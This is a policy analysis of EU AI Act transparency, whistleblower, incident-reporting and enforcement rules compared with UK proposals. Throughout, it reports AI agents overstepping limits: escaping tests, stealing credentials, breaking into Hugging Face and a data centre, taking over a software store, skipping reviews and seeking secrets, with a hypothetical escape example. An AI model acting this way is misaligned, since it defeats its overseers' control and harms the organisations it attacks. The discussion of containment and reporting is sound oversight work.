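Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation and keep it up to date, unless the open-source exemption applies. Annex XI of the AI Act sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, how the provider trained it, where the training data came from, and how much computation and energy the training took. For an upper-tier model, the provider must also describe its evaluation methods and results, any adversarial testing, and the changes it made to align the model's behaviour.

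Providers give the AI Office this documentation only when it asks, so the Office could supervise a model for months without having read it. The Code of Practice partly addresses this for upper-tier models, because signatories send the Office their safety framework and Model Report around the time of release. Signatories also keep old versions of the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, which would help an investigator work out what a company knew at launch.

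A provider can't leave trade secrets out of what it gives the Office. In return, officials must keep the information confidential and ask only for what they need.

### What goes to companies that build on a model

Annex XII has a shorter list of what a provider must tell companies that build on its model. The provider must explain what the model is for, how to integrate it, what kinds of input it accepts, how long inputs can be, and what sort of data it was trained on. Under the Code's standard form, the AI Office gets the number of parameters to two significant figures, while a company building on the model gets a range, such as 100 billion to 500 billion. If the company asks for further information it needs, a provider that has signed the Code should normally answer within 14 days.

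Annex XII's list does not include test results. A firm that makes hospital software is entitled to know how long a document the model can read, but not expressly entitled to know how often the model gets a drug dose wrong. The firm could argue that it needs the error rate because the Act says the information must give it a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The provider could reply that the error rate is confidential business information, which the Act also protects. A small firm would probably give up and run its own tests.

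The Act gives the firm a right to complain to the AI Office. The Commission has set up a complaints tool separate from its whistleblower channel, according to *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a notice from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

### What the public gets

The summary of training data is the only document about a model's contents that the Act itself requires providers to publish. In the Commission's template, providers list the main datasets, describe any use of customers' data and model-generated data, and name the largest websites from which they collected material. For most companies, these are the top 10 per cent of internet domains by the amount of content taken. A novelist can therefore find out whether a site that hosts pirated books is on the list, but not whether her own book was in the data. The figures are also coarse, with one band for the amount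 of text running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

The training summary was more a concession to copyright holders than a safety measure, and it reveals almost nothing about what a model can do. Information about a model's dangers comes from the summaries of safety frameworks and Model Reports that signatories publish under the Code. A Model Report summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards, but only at a high level. Signatories must publish these summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can skip the summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

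| Who receives it | Document | When | What the provider may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Technical documentation (Annex XI) | On request | No exception for trade secrets |
| AI Office | Safety framework and Model Report (Code) | Around release | Detailed test results, for up to 15 business days |
| Companies building on the model | Integration information (Annex XII) | When they intend to use the model | Trade secrets and confidential business information |
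| The public | Training data summary | By release | Individual works and smaller websites |
| The public | Summaries of the framework and Model Report (Code) | No fixed date | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

### The British position

The UK has no comparable rules for model developers. At the business committee's hearing on 13 October, Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, confirmed that the regime was entirely voluntary for the moment, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the same hearing that the institute does not certify, approve or reject models. Customers therefore learn little about a model's safety from a company's statement that AISI has tested it.

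The companies disagreed about whether this should change. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said the rules should be mandatory. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI wanted some mandatory elements, starting with incident reports. Google DeepMind's representative would not endorse a legal framework when asked directly and said the company's priority was standards. Meta's representative pointed to Britain's existing sector regulators.

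Burnham's position is somewhere between requiring transparency and requesting it. On 30 November he listed transparency as the second of his four principles and spoke of developers "having to be transparent about what they know" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). That sounds like a duty, but the government's announcement says only that he has asked the companies to be transparent.

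The Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for mandatory transparency at every stage of an AI system's life, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns*. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, explained this mainly as people's right to know when AI is involved in decisions about them. That would help someone whose benefit claim a computer had rejected, but it is different from disclosing what a new model can do, such as whether it can break into the benefits system.

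### What a legal duty would add

AI companies already publish a good deal of information. Anthropic and OpenAI issue long system cards with new models, and both published embarrassing details about the summer's incidents. One could reasonably ask what a law would achieve beyond requiring them to do what they do now.

A legal duty to disclose capabilities and risks would stop providers from going back on their commitments. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported campaigners' concern that Google DeepMind was failing to keep its public commitments on testing and transparency because of a new way of releasing models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model in March 2025, and critics could do little except complain until it published the first safety document about three weeks later.

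A duty also lets a regulator reject an inadequate answer. According to the Euronews report that Constantin describes, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents after the summer's incidents, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. AISI could have asked the same questions, but it would have had to accept whatever answers it got.

California has gone further with published promises. METR's *Frontier AI regulations* explains that the state's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and makes the commitments in it legally binding, with a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. This is attractive because it lets a court enforce what would otherwise be a public relations document. But a company that can be fined for breaking its promises has a good reason to promise less. Such a rule probably needs to set minimum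 content for the frameworks, or they will get vaguer each year.

The stronger objection to compulsory disclosure is that it could make companies less candid. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7 had kept attacking a system it had identified as real. A lawyer preparing a compulsory filing might well have wanted to leave that out. A law could reduce this problem by penalising companies more heavily for omissions than for the problems they disclose, and by letting them send the most candid material only to the regulator.

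### How published information can mislead

A summary can be accurate without giving readers enough information to check a company's claims. In the earlier example, two invented companies' models got identical test results but landed in different tiers because each company set its own threshold. The company with the higher threshold could truthfully publish that its model "did not reach tier 3 for cyber offence", and a reader comparing the two summaries would conclude that this model was safer. Readers would need the thresholds and raw results to see that the models had performed identically.

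Raw results are also hard to compare, because companies choose their own tests and scoring methods. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 20 per cent of attempts. One company might publish that figure. Another might give the model ten attempts and count the task as solved if any of them works, which would give an expected score of about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰) if the attempts are independent. Both figures are correct, but the second may be closer to what a patient attacker could do.

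A regulator could fix much of this with little effort by requiring every published result to state the number of attempts, the tools and budget, whether the safeguards were on, and who ran the test. Requiring everyone to use the same tests would make comparison even easier, but it would also give companies a reason to train their models for those tests.

Timing matters because a customer who reads about a model's weakness three weeks after adopting it may already have built the model into a product. The Code sets no deadline for the public summaries, which seems a strange omission when the full report to the AI Office has a deadline counted in business days.

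### A redacted assessment of Anthropic

Redaction is harder to fix, because some of it is justified. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, shows the difficulty. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

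Outsiders can see that METR was willing to contradict its host, since it also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. They can also see where text was redacted and the company's reason for redacting it. This is better than a system card that leaves out an awkward result with no sign of the omission.

Outsiders can't check METR's estimate of the speed-up. Another analyst with the same data might have arrived at 1.5 times or three times, or attributed more of the speed-up to extra computing power. Readers also can't easily judge how far progress on well-specified tasks indicates progress on the vaguer parts of research, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. Anyone who accepts the figure is therefore relying on METR's judgement, which may be perfectly sensible.

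Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If the evidence included research methods, publishing it could have helped competitors and sped up the process that worries people. But a company that only wanted to protect its commercial lead would give the same reason, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, raised the redactions with Burnham on 30 November. Burnham answered that he had been talking to the laboratories, including Anthropic, and that even people there were worried about the pace of development and the lack of guardrails.

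None of this justifies withholding the evidence from a regulator, because a regulator does not build competing models. A sensible rule would let companies redact the public version but require them to give officials the full version and a reason for each redaction. Officials could then overrule redactions. The public would still have to trust these officials, who would be accountable to Parliament or the EU institutions.

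### Whistleblowers as a second channel

Even a regulator with the full version sees only what the company wrote down. Employees may know about a test that nobody recorded or a warning that a manager ignored.

In November 2025 the Commission opened a reporting tool for people connected professionally with AI providers. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, notes that employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can all use it, and that they can stay anonymous. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* pointed out that early users would have no legal protection from retaliation until August 2026, and the Commission acknowledged the gap. Anonymity gives some protection, but an employer can often guess who reported a failed test if only five people knew about it.

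Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It prohibits dismissal and other retaliation against people who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. Once a dismissed employee shows that they made a report, the employer must prove that it dismissed them for another, justified reason. The Directive protects reports made inside the company or to an authority. It protects public disclosure in narrower circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act or the danger is imminent.

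The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October shows why the burden of proof matters. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it remains committed to outside evaluation. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies ever sharing its intellectual property.

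Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because the evidence is inside OpenAI. The three warned that their dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking, which is quite possible even if OpenAI acted properly. The EU Directive might not have covered Balesni's conversations even if he had worked in Paris, because a conversation with an outside evaluator is neither an internal report nor a report to an authority.

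Britain's general whistleblowing law protects workers who reveal a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health and safety, among other things, but it is poorly suited to frontier AI. Developers have so few legal duties that an employee who knows a safety report is misleading may have no breach to point to. The health and safety ground applies when someone's safety has been, is or is "likely" to be in danger. In *Kraus v Penna*, a 2004 case about legal obligations, the Employment Appeal Tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. A researcher who thought a model had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe would fall well short of that test.

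AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), written for American legislators, recommends protecting whistleblowers who disclose any possible risk or breach of the law, provided they reasonably believe what they disclose. This would protect some mistaken reports, but a report to a regulator does not stop a release, and an official can decide that the employee was wrong.

The last of the ten gaps identified by the Commons committee is insufficient protection for whistleblowers. According to SCL, former employees told the committee about commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives to speaking up, and the committee wants the government to create protected channels. Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, reports that one of these former employees, a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI over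 safety, said he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public and that the company had stopped the publication of some internal research and forecasts. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, described resistance inside the company to calling its technology dangerous, but he left in late 2024 and accepted that the culture may have changed since. Their evidence therefore supports a general rule better than it supports any conclusion about OpenAI today.

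The financial pressure can be severe, because much of these employees' pay is equity in the company. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements required departing employees to promise not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped those terms after they became public.

British law already voids any contract term that prevents a worker from making a protected disclosure, but that may not be enough. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* argues that similar American proposals help only after someone has spoken. A researcher still deciding whether to speak may be deterred by a threatening agreement and an employer with far more money for lawyers, even though a court would refuse to enforce the agreement. US securities regulators deal with this by fining companies for using such agreements, even if the companies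 never try to enforce them. A British AI bill could do the same, and name the new regulator as a body to which staff can safely report.

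## Reporting and investigating incidents

When a model has caused harm, a regulator needs to hear about it quickly from someone who knows what happened. EU law requires the model's provider to report it. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill places the reporting duty mainly on organisations that run essential services, which are more likely to be the victims of an escaped AI agent than to have developed it.

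### The EU's reporting duty

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, all providers of upper-tier models must track serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. They must also tell national authorities where appropriate. Providers of lower-tier models have no such duty.

The Act defines a serious incident by its outcome. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

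- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Legislators wrote the AI Act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* discusses it in connection with Article 73, a separate reporting rule for high-risk systems. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains Article 73 but does not cover model providers' duty to report. This gap matters because the definition does not list hacking. If an agent stole a company's private code and nobody was hurt, its provider could argue that the theft was not serious harm to property.

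The Code of Practice closes this gap for its signatories by adding serious cybersecurity breaches. Samwald and colleagues set four deadlines for the first report:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
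| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

A provider has longer to report a death than a cyberattack. This is probably because a cyberattack may still be spreading, so an early warning can limit the damage, whereas it can take time to establish whether a model contributed to someone's death.

The time limit for reporting runs from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, which can be well after the harm. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that a reasonable suspicion, rather than proof, that the model caused a disruption is enough.

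The first report covers the dates, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model involved and the provider's response. The provider can explain the root cause later. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the provider must then send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* records that the Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025.

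A provider that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, has the same legal duty but no fixed deadlines. It could argue that three weeks was a reasonable time to investigate a complicated hack, and the AI Office would have to show that the delay was undue. The Code's five-day deadline would be an obvious comparison, but it wouldn't be binding. xAI would find the delay harder to defend because it signed the safety and security chapter, although missing a deadline would not by itself breach the Act.

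These deadlines start only once the provider notices an incident. Anthropic found the earliest known intrusion, from April, only in a review that began in late July, so no deadline would have been running in the meantime. The Code asks signatories to look for incidents by following media reports, research papers and incident databases, and by giving users and other companies a clear way to report problems. These methods would probably have missed the intrusions, because the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed them either.

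Good records matter more in such cases. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission reasons that providers need to keep records beforehand because the relevant information is scattered and may have disappeared by the time they learn of an incident. Anthropic could find an April intrusion in July only because it still had the April logs.

The Commission also says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this with reporting personal data breaches, which does not automatically lead to sanctions, but adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice. A report still gives the AI Office a reason to ask questions, so a provider with a borderline case has some incentive to decide that the incident was not serious.

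### How AI agents got into the UK bill

The bill the government introduced in November 2025 was about cyber incidents in general. Under the existing rules, no one has to report that an attacker has taken control of a hospital's network until the hospital's services suffer. The UK government's *Incident reporting* (2025) explains that the bill would also cover attacks likely to have a significant effect later. An organisation would send its regulator a short notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident and a full report within 72 hours, with copies to the NCSC. Data centres, digital services and managed service providers would then have to warn customers likely to have been affected.

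The summer's incidents led some peers to ask for rules on AI itself. An amendment from Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would have added "an AI product or service" to the bill. In early September, ministers refused to bring AI vendors into it. Mondaq reports that some people in government did not want the bill to cover too many subjects. That reason is less convincing because ministers proposed 64 amendments themselves, some of which created a new regime for high-risk vendors.

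Their position changed on 12 October, when Narayan, the AI minister, warned in a speech at Imperial College London that autonomous AI systems could make failures and deliberate misuse far more serious. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, promised to explore strengthening the bill against loss of control over AI systems and to look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. The NCSC and AISI were already working on how to respond to an incident involving AI agents, which the government thought could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies it normally plans for.

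The government tabled a new clause on 19 October, and the Lords agreed to it on 26 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the aim was to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. It says secondary legislation and consultation with industry would follow. The package would also restrict sharing information abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

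Smith complained before the Lords vote that ministers had introduced the clause at the last stage for substantive amendments, leaving Parliament one day to examine it. The Commons debated it in late November, but the debate clarified little. According to Miller, when the Labour MP Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

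The bill had probably not become law by the start of December. A bill that starts in the Commons has to go back there if the Lords change it, and both Houses must agree on the same text before royal assent. Even after royal assent, the reporting duties would not start until the government brought them into force through further regulations. The government plans to consult on how large an effect must be to count as significant.

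### What the clause does

The clause lets the government gather information about incidents caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and provides for inspections and penalties. The government also plans to require organisations to notify the authorities of such an incident and preserve the evidence, according to its factsheet on its agentic AI resilience measures. These duties would apply only to regulated persons under the network and information systems rules.

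Ministers will define the key terms later in regulations, and their definitions could substantially change the clause's effect. Suppose a water company lets an agent adjust its pumps without monitoring it, and the agent shuts down the wrong pump. Miller argues that the clause might not cover this, because a company cannot lose oversight it never had. The regulations could prevent this by defining a loss of oversight to include a failure to establish any. Otherwise, a company that never monitors its agents could escape a duty that applies to a more careful competitor.

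The planned duty to preserve evidence also needs to start before the water company notices the fault, because by then the company could already have routinely deleted the agent's logs. The regulations would need to set a minimum period for keeping them.

### How far the clause reaches

Smith is right that the clause would not exempt a company simply for being foreign. But her claim that it would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world relies on regulators designating AI developers as critical suppliers to essential services, and designation would reach only some developers.

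Other critics think the clause barely affects AI companies. When Narayan announced his plans in October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that incident reporting was "the most modest measure on the table" and might apply only to the operators of essential services, as the "victims", and not to AI companies. The clause the government tabled a week later covers only regulated persons, which largely supports her view.

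Some AI developers are nevertheless probably regulated persons already because of their other businesses. The 2018 rules cover cloud computing services, which Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell in the UK. If an agent running part of Google's UK cloud service got out of control, the clause could plausibly apply. It is much less clear that the clause would cover an agent that escaped from a Google DeepMind test unconnected with the cloud service. The clause would be less likely to cover OpenAI and Anthropic unless a regulator designated them as critical suppliers or they ran a large enough data centre in the UK.

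The clause could also affect developers through their customers. A power company that has to give its regulator an agent's logs will need to get them from the developer if the agent runs on the developer's servers. The company's contract would presumably require the developer to provide them. The logs would help an investigator find out what the agent did at the power company, but would reveal little about how the developer trained or tested the model.

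For now, Polo's interpretation is more accurate than Smith's. Ministers have given themselves room to expand the rules through regulations and designations, but they have not put a general reporting duty on frontier developers. In November, the Commons business committee listed the lack of such a duty as the sixth of ten gaps.

### A worked example

Suppose the bill and its regulations are in force by June 2028 and ministers have kept the planned deadlines. A provider in California has signed the EU Code and is testing an upper-tier model that it already sells in Europe.

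On Monday 5 June, an agent running on the model escapes from the test and steals credentials from an American code-hosting platform. The next day it uses them to get into a data centre near London and copy customer data. It also tries to log in to a hospital trust in Leeds, but the trust's security system blocks it. The data centre and the trust both notice at 9am on Wednesday 7 June. The provider realises on Monday 12 June that its agent was responsible.

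| Organisation | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | To Ofcom and the NCSC by 9am on Thursday 8 June | Full report by 9am on Saturday 10 June; warnings to affected customers afterwards |
| Hospital trust | None, because the attack did not affect its systems | None |
| Code platform | To the Information Commission and the NCSC within 24 hours of noticing, if it is a regulated digital service and the impact in the UK is significant | Full report within 72 hours; warnings to affected customers afterwards |
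| Provider, under the EU Code | To the AI Office by Saturday 17 June | First update by 15 July; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Provider, under the UK bill | None, unless it is a regulated person | None |

The data centre has to report the theft only if it counts as significant, which the regulations would determine. If the stolen data identified people, the data centre would probably also have to notify the Information Commission under data protection law, and the platform might have to as well. If the provider resolved the incident on 31 July, its final report to the AI Office would be due by 29 September.

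Ofcom hears about the attack nine days before the provider's deadline in Brussels, but the data centre can report only that there was an intruder. It does not know that the intruder was an AI agent, or that another company had lost control of it. The clause on AI agents does little to help, because a data centre can't report a loss of control it doesn't know about. The provider learns what happened on 12 June, but the bill does not require it to tell Ofcom, the NCSC or AISI. It would probably tell them anyway, but they would be relying on its goodwill.

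The British authorities also could not rely on the AI Office for information. The bill would let them share information with EU partners, but a British law cannot require the AI Office to share anything in return.

The provider's duty to report to the AI Office also depends on the model being on sale. If the agent had been running on an unreleased research model, the provider could have argued that the Act did not apply during testing. If that argument succeeded, no provider in the example would have to report the escape under either regime. AISI would not have to report an escape from one of its own tests under the clause either, because it is not a regulated person. It did, however, publish a detailed account of its July incident within a week of discovering it.

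OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in the day after it discovered the link. It is unclear whether the EU's reporting deadline applied, but it would have made little difference to the timing. The warnings that could have prevented the break-in came before the incident was serious enough to report.

### The argument over near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. OpenAI had at least two in the weeks before the break-in. Its agents had internet access in May, and on 5 July staff discovered that the agents had taken over a software store.

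Under the EU Code, a provider would have had to report either event separately to the AI Office only if it had led to one of the listed harms. A near miss can require a signatory to review its safety framework. A provider must also include connected near misses in its analysis of a serious incident, which it carries out only after harm has happened.

The UK bill requires data centres to report an incident that "could have had" a significant impact. A hospital or a power company must report an incident only if it has already affected the operation or security of its systems, although the wider damage can still lie in the future. A hospital must therefore report an attacker waiting inside its network, but not one it keeps out. The law firm Pinsent Masons says that the bill's reporting triggers include near misses, which is true for data centres but not for hospitals or power companies. Baroness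 Neville-Jones proposed narrowing the bill's definition by replacing "capable of having" an effect with "likely to have" one, according to UK Parliament's list of 21 August. The clause on AI agents did not add a compulsory rule for near misses, and Miller describes reporting them as voluntary.

PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, had asked MPs for such a rule in January. It argued that regulators might overlook a small failure with an unusual cause, because an incident's significance under the bill depended on measures such as how many people it affected and how long it lasted. If an agent misbehaves in a new way at a water company and an engineer stops it in time, nobody reports it. A hospital that uses the same model could have the same problem with no engineer watching. PauseAI UK wanted new kinds of AI failure to count towards an incident's significance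 even when someone had prevented the harm. It also wanted the authorities to pass technical details to AISI within 72 hours, because AISI received no incident data under the bill.

This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on agreeing with PauseAI UK about a pause. Its weak point is that the water company would have to judge whether a failure is new. The company's staff know about pumps but have probably never seen another company's agent logs. PauseAI UK suggests that regulators keep a register of known failures and that companies report when in doubt, which would help but would also produce more reports.

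Miller, the chief technology officer of the AI security company HelmGuard, says the company's own agents changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and installed unapproved software. One tried to obtain secrets from the company's live systems before HelmGuard's defences stopped it. The problems were buried 50 to 100 steps into otherwise ordinary tasks. Miller's industry would sell the monitoring, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but his experience is consistent with what the larger companies found when they searched their logs.

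Polo's objection about "victims" matters even more for near misses than for completed attacks. A victim may notice a successful intrusion, although those in the Anthropic case did not. But a hospital cannot report that an agent in a Californian laboratory took over a software store and got no further, because only the provider knows. A rule limited to British operators would therefore miss the warnings that mattered most in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI itself supports compulsory incident reports.

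The main objection to compulsory reporting is the number of reports it could generate. If agents had tried a forbidden action in 1 per cent of the roughly 141,000 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, a strict rule would have produced about 1,400 reports from one company's tests. Most would have described an agent requesting a web page and being refused. A regulator could easily miss a report that needed urgent follow-up.

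Companies and regulators would also disagree over what to count, which may partly explain why California's attorney general alleges far more losses of control at OpenAI than the company has disclosed. Some tests are designed to see whether an agent will try to escape. Counting every escape attempt in these tests as a near miss would make the companies that test most carefully look the most dangerous, and might discourage them from testing.

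A workable rule could require providers to report promptly whenever an agent got past a control that was supposed to stop it, even if no harm followed. Providers would report attempts that the controls stopped as totals, perhaps every three months. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report both the May internet access and the July takeover of the software store, but not each blocked web request individually. The July report might have come too late, since agents reached the internet again three days after staff found the problem. The May report would have given a regulator more than a month to ask what OpenAI had done about the internet access.

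The reports would also have to be comparable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* proposes that the US government's AI testing centre create a standard format for incidents and near misses. The format would cover blocked attempts and contained injections, where someone hides instructions in material an agent reads but the agent's defences limit the damage. A British or European regulator could adopt the same format so that companies would not have to describe one event in several ways.

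Companies will be wary of reporting their mistakes to an authority, especially if someone suing them could later obtain the reports. Aviation offers a partial model. British airlines, pilots and engineers have to report many events that hurt nobody, and the law limits employers' power to punish them for honest mistakes they report. A similar rule for AI could keep near-miss reports confidential and protect a company from penalties for the reported event, unless the company had been reckless or had hidden something. But people in aviation have had decades to agree on lists of reportable events, while AI regulators would be writing their first list for a technology that changes every few months.

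## Stopping a model and penalising its provider

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make a provider fix a model, restrict it or take it off the EU market, and to fine a provider that breaks the rules. British regulators have no power to prevent the release of a model that poses unacceptable risks, as ITPro noted in its account of the human rights committee's report. Ministers have rejected two proposals that would have changed this.

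### The Commission's steps

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act let the Commission investigate a provider and intervene, and Article 101 lets it impose fines.

| Step | What the Commission can do | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Demand documents and answers | A stated legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Structured dialogue | Discuss the problem with the provider | Nothing; this step is optional |
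| Evaluation | Examine the model itself | Insufficient information about compliance, or a need to investigate systemic risks |
| Mitigation | Require the provider to reduce a risk | An evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Limit or end the model's supply in the EU | A judgement that this is necessary and appropriate |
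| Fine | Penalise the provider | A finding that it broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

The Commission does not have to go through every step, and could fine a provider for misleading answers without evaluating its model. It can hold a dialogue with the provider before a request, an evaluation or a measure, and that dialogue can settle the case. For example, if the filters on a model's hacking functions fail during an evaluation, the provider might offer to limit those functions to vetted security firms within a month. The Commission can then make that offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

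Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission "request" measures from a provider, and a provider that ignores a request risks a fine. The Commission cannot itself switch off a model, so it depends on the provider to comply.

Article 93, as enacted in 2024, lets the Commission directly demand compliance with the lower-tier duties but, oddly, does not mention the safety duties in Article 55. If a provider manages systemic risk badly, the Commission can require mitigation after evaluating the model, restrict the model, or fine the provider for the breach. The article also has no separate fast procedure for emergencies, although the Commission can restrict a model before finishing an evaluation.

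The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum when turnover is above €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €400 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million, and one with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million.

These are the maximum fines. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the provider has made, including under the Code of Practice. Before deciding, it must show the provider its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. The provider can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

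For a large company, 3 per cent of turnover is about 11 days' revenue. Basing the fine on the previous year's turnover also favours fast-growing companies. If a provider's turnover rose from €5 billion to €20 billion in a year, the maximum fine in the second year would be €150 million, or 0.75 per cent of that year's turnover. A company that expected a large commercial advantage from launching early might accept such a fine. Losing the EU market would usually cost more. If the same provider made a fifth of its €20 billion in the EU, withdrawing all its models there for a year would cost it €4 billion in sales.

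### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious test of these powers concerns the agents that attacked outside organisations during the summer. On 9 October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the AI Act's scientific panel that the AI Office had sent its first requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world. In Dublin five days later she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She did not name the recipients. According to Constantin, Euronews identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

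The panel's only publicly known role in the case was as the audience for Virkkunen's first speech. It could issue a qualified alert about either company's models, but there is no public sign that it has.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, although the decision could slip to January. The same people said the Commission had asked for more detail about the breaches and whether any EU-based organisations were affected. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same position two days later.

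The requests are therefore on record, but the proceedings are only a reported plan, and the Commission has not found that either company broke the law. Opening proceedings would mean only that the Commission thought the case worth a formal investigation, and the companies would still have the right to respond before any fine.

According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but it would have to win the dispute over whether the Act covers testing. The dates are also a difficulty, because Anthropic's known intrusions began in April and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, before the Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August. The duties already applied, but the companies could reasonably argue that the Commission cannot punish earlier conduct. It would have a stronger case against a failure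 that continued after that date. California's attorney general alleges that another OpenAI agent escaped on 20 September, which would be relevant if he can prove it. An inadequate or misleading reply to the October requests would also be a new breach.

A withdrawal order would be poorly suited to these cases. OpenAI never put the research model that did most of the damage on the market, so the Commission cannot order it withdrawn. The weaknesses were mainly in how the companies isolated and monitored their tests, and withdrawing Claude or ChatGPT from European customers would not fix those weaknesses. Binding commitments on containment would be more useful, perhaps with a fine if the Commission can establish a breach.

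### The British shutdown proposals

The UK's nearest equivalent to a power of withdrawal would have been an emergency "kill switch", which Alex Sobel proposed in the Commons in spring 2026 as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, by ControlAI, the campaign group that worked with Sobel on the amendment, describes a last-resort power for a minister to shut down data centres in the UK.

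Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes a proposed power that would have let the minister turn off a data centre or an AI system that posed a catastrophic risk to people's lives, essential services or national security. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment in advance and practise using it. The government would have to give them as much notice as possible, so that they could challenge the decision in the High Court. After a shutdown, an operator would have to reduce the risk and set up incident monitoring before resuming.

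Eleven MPs supported the amendment, including the Conservative former science minister George Freeman. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, said it would help if someone were using British data centres to launch cyberattacks or developing superintelligence in Britain.

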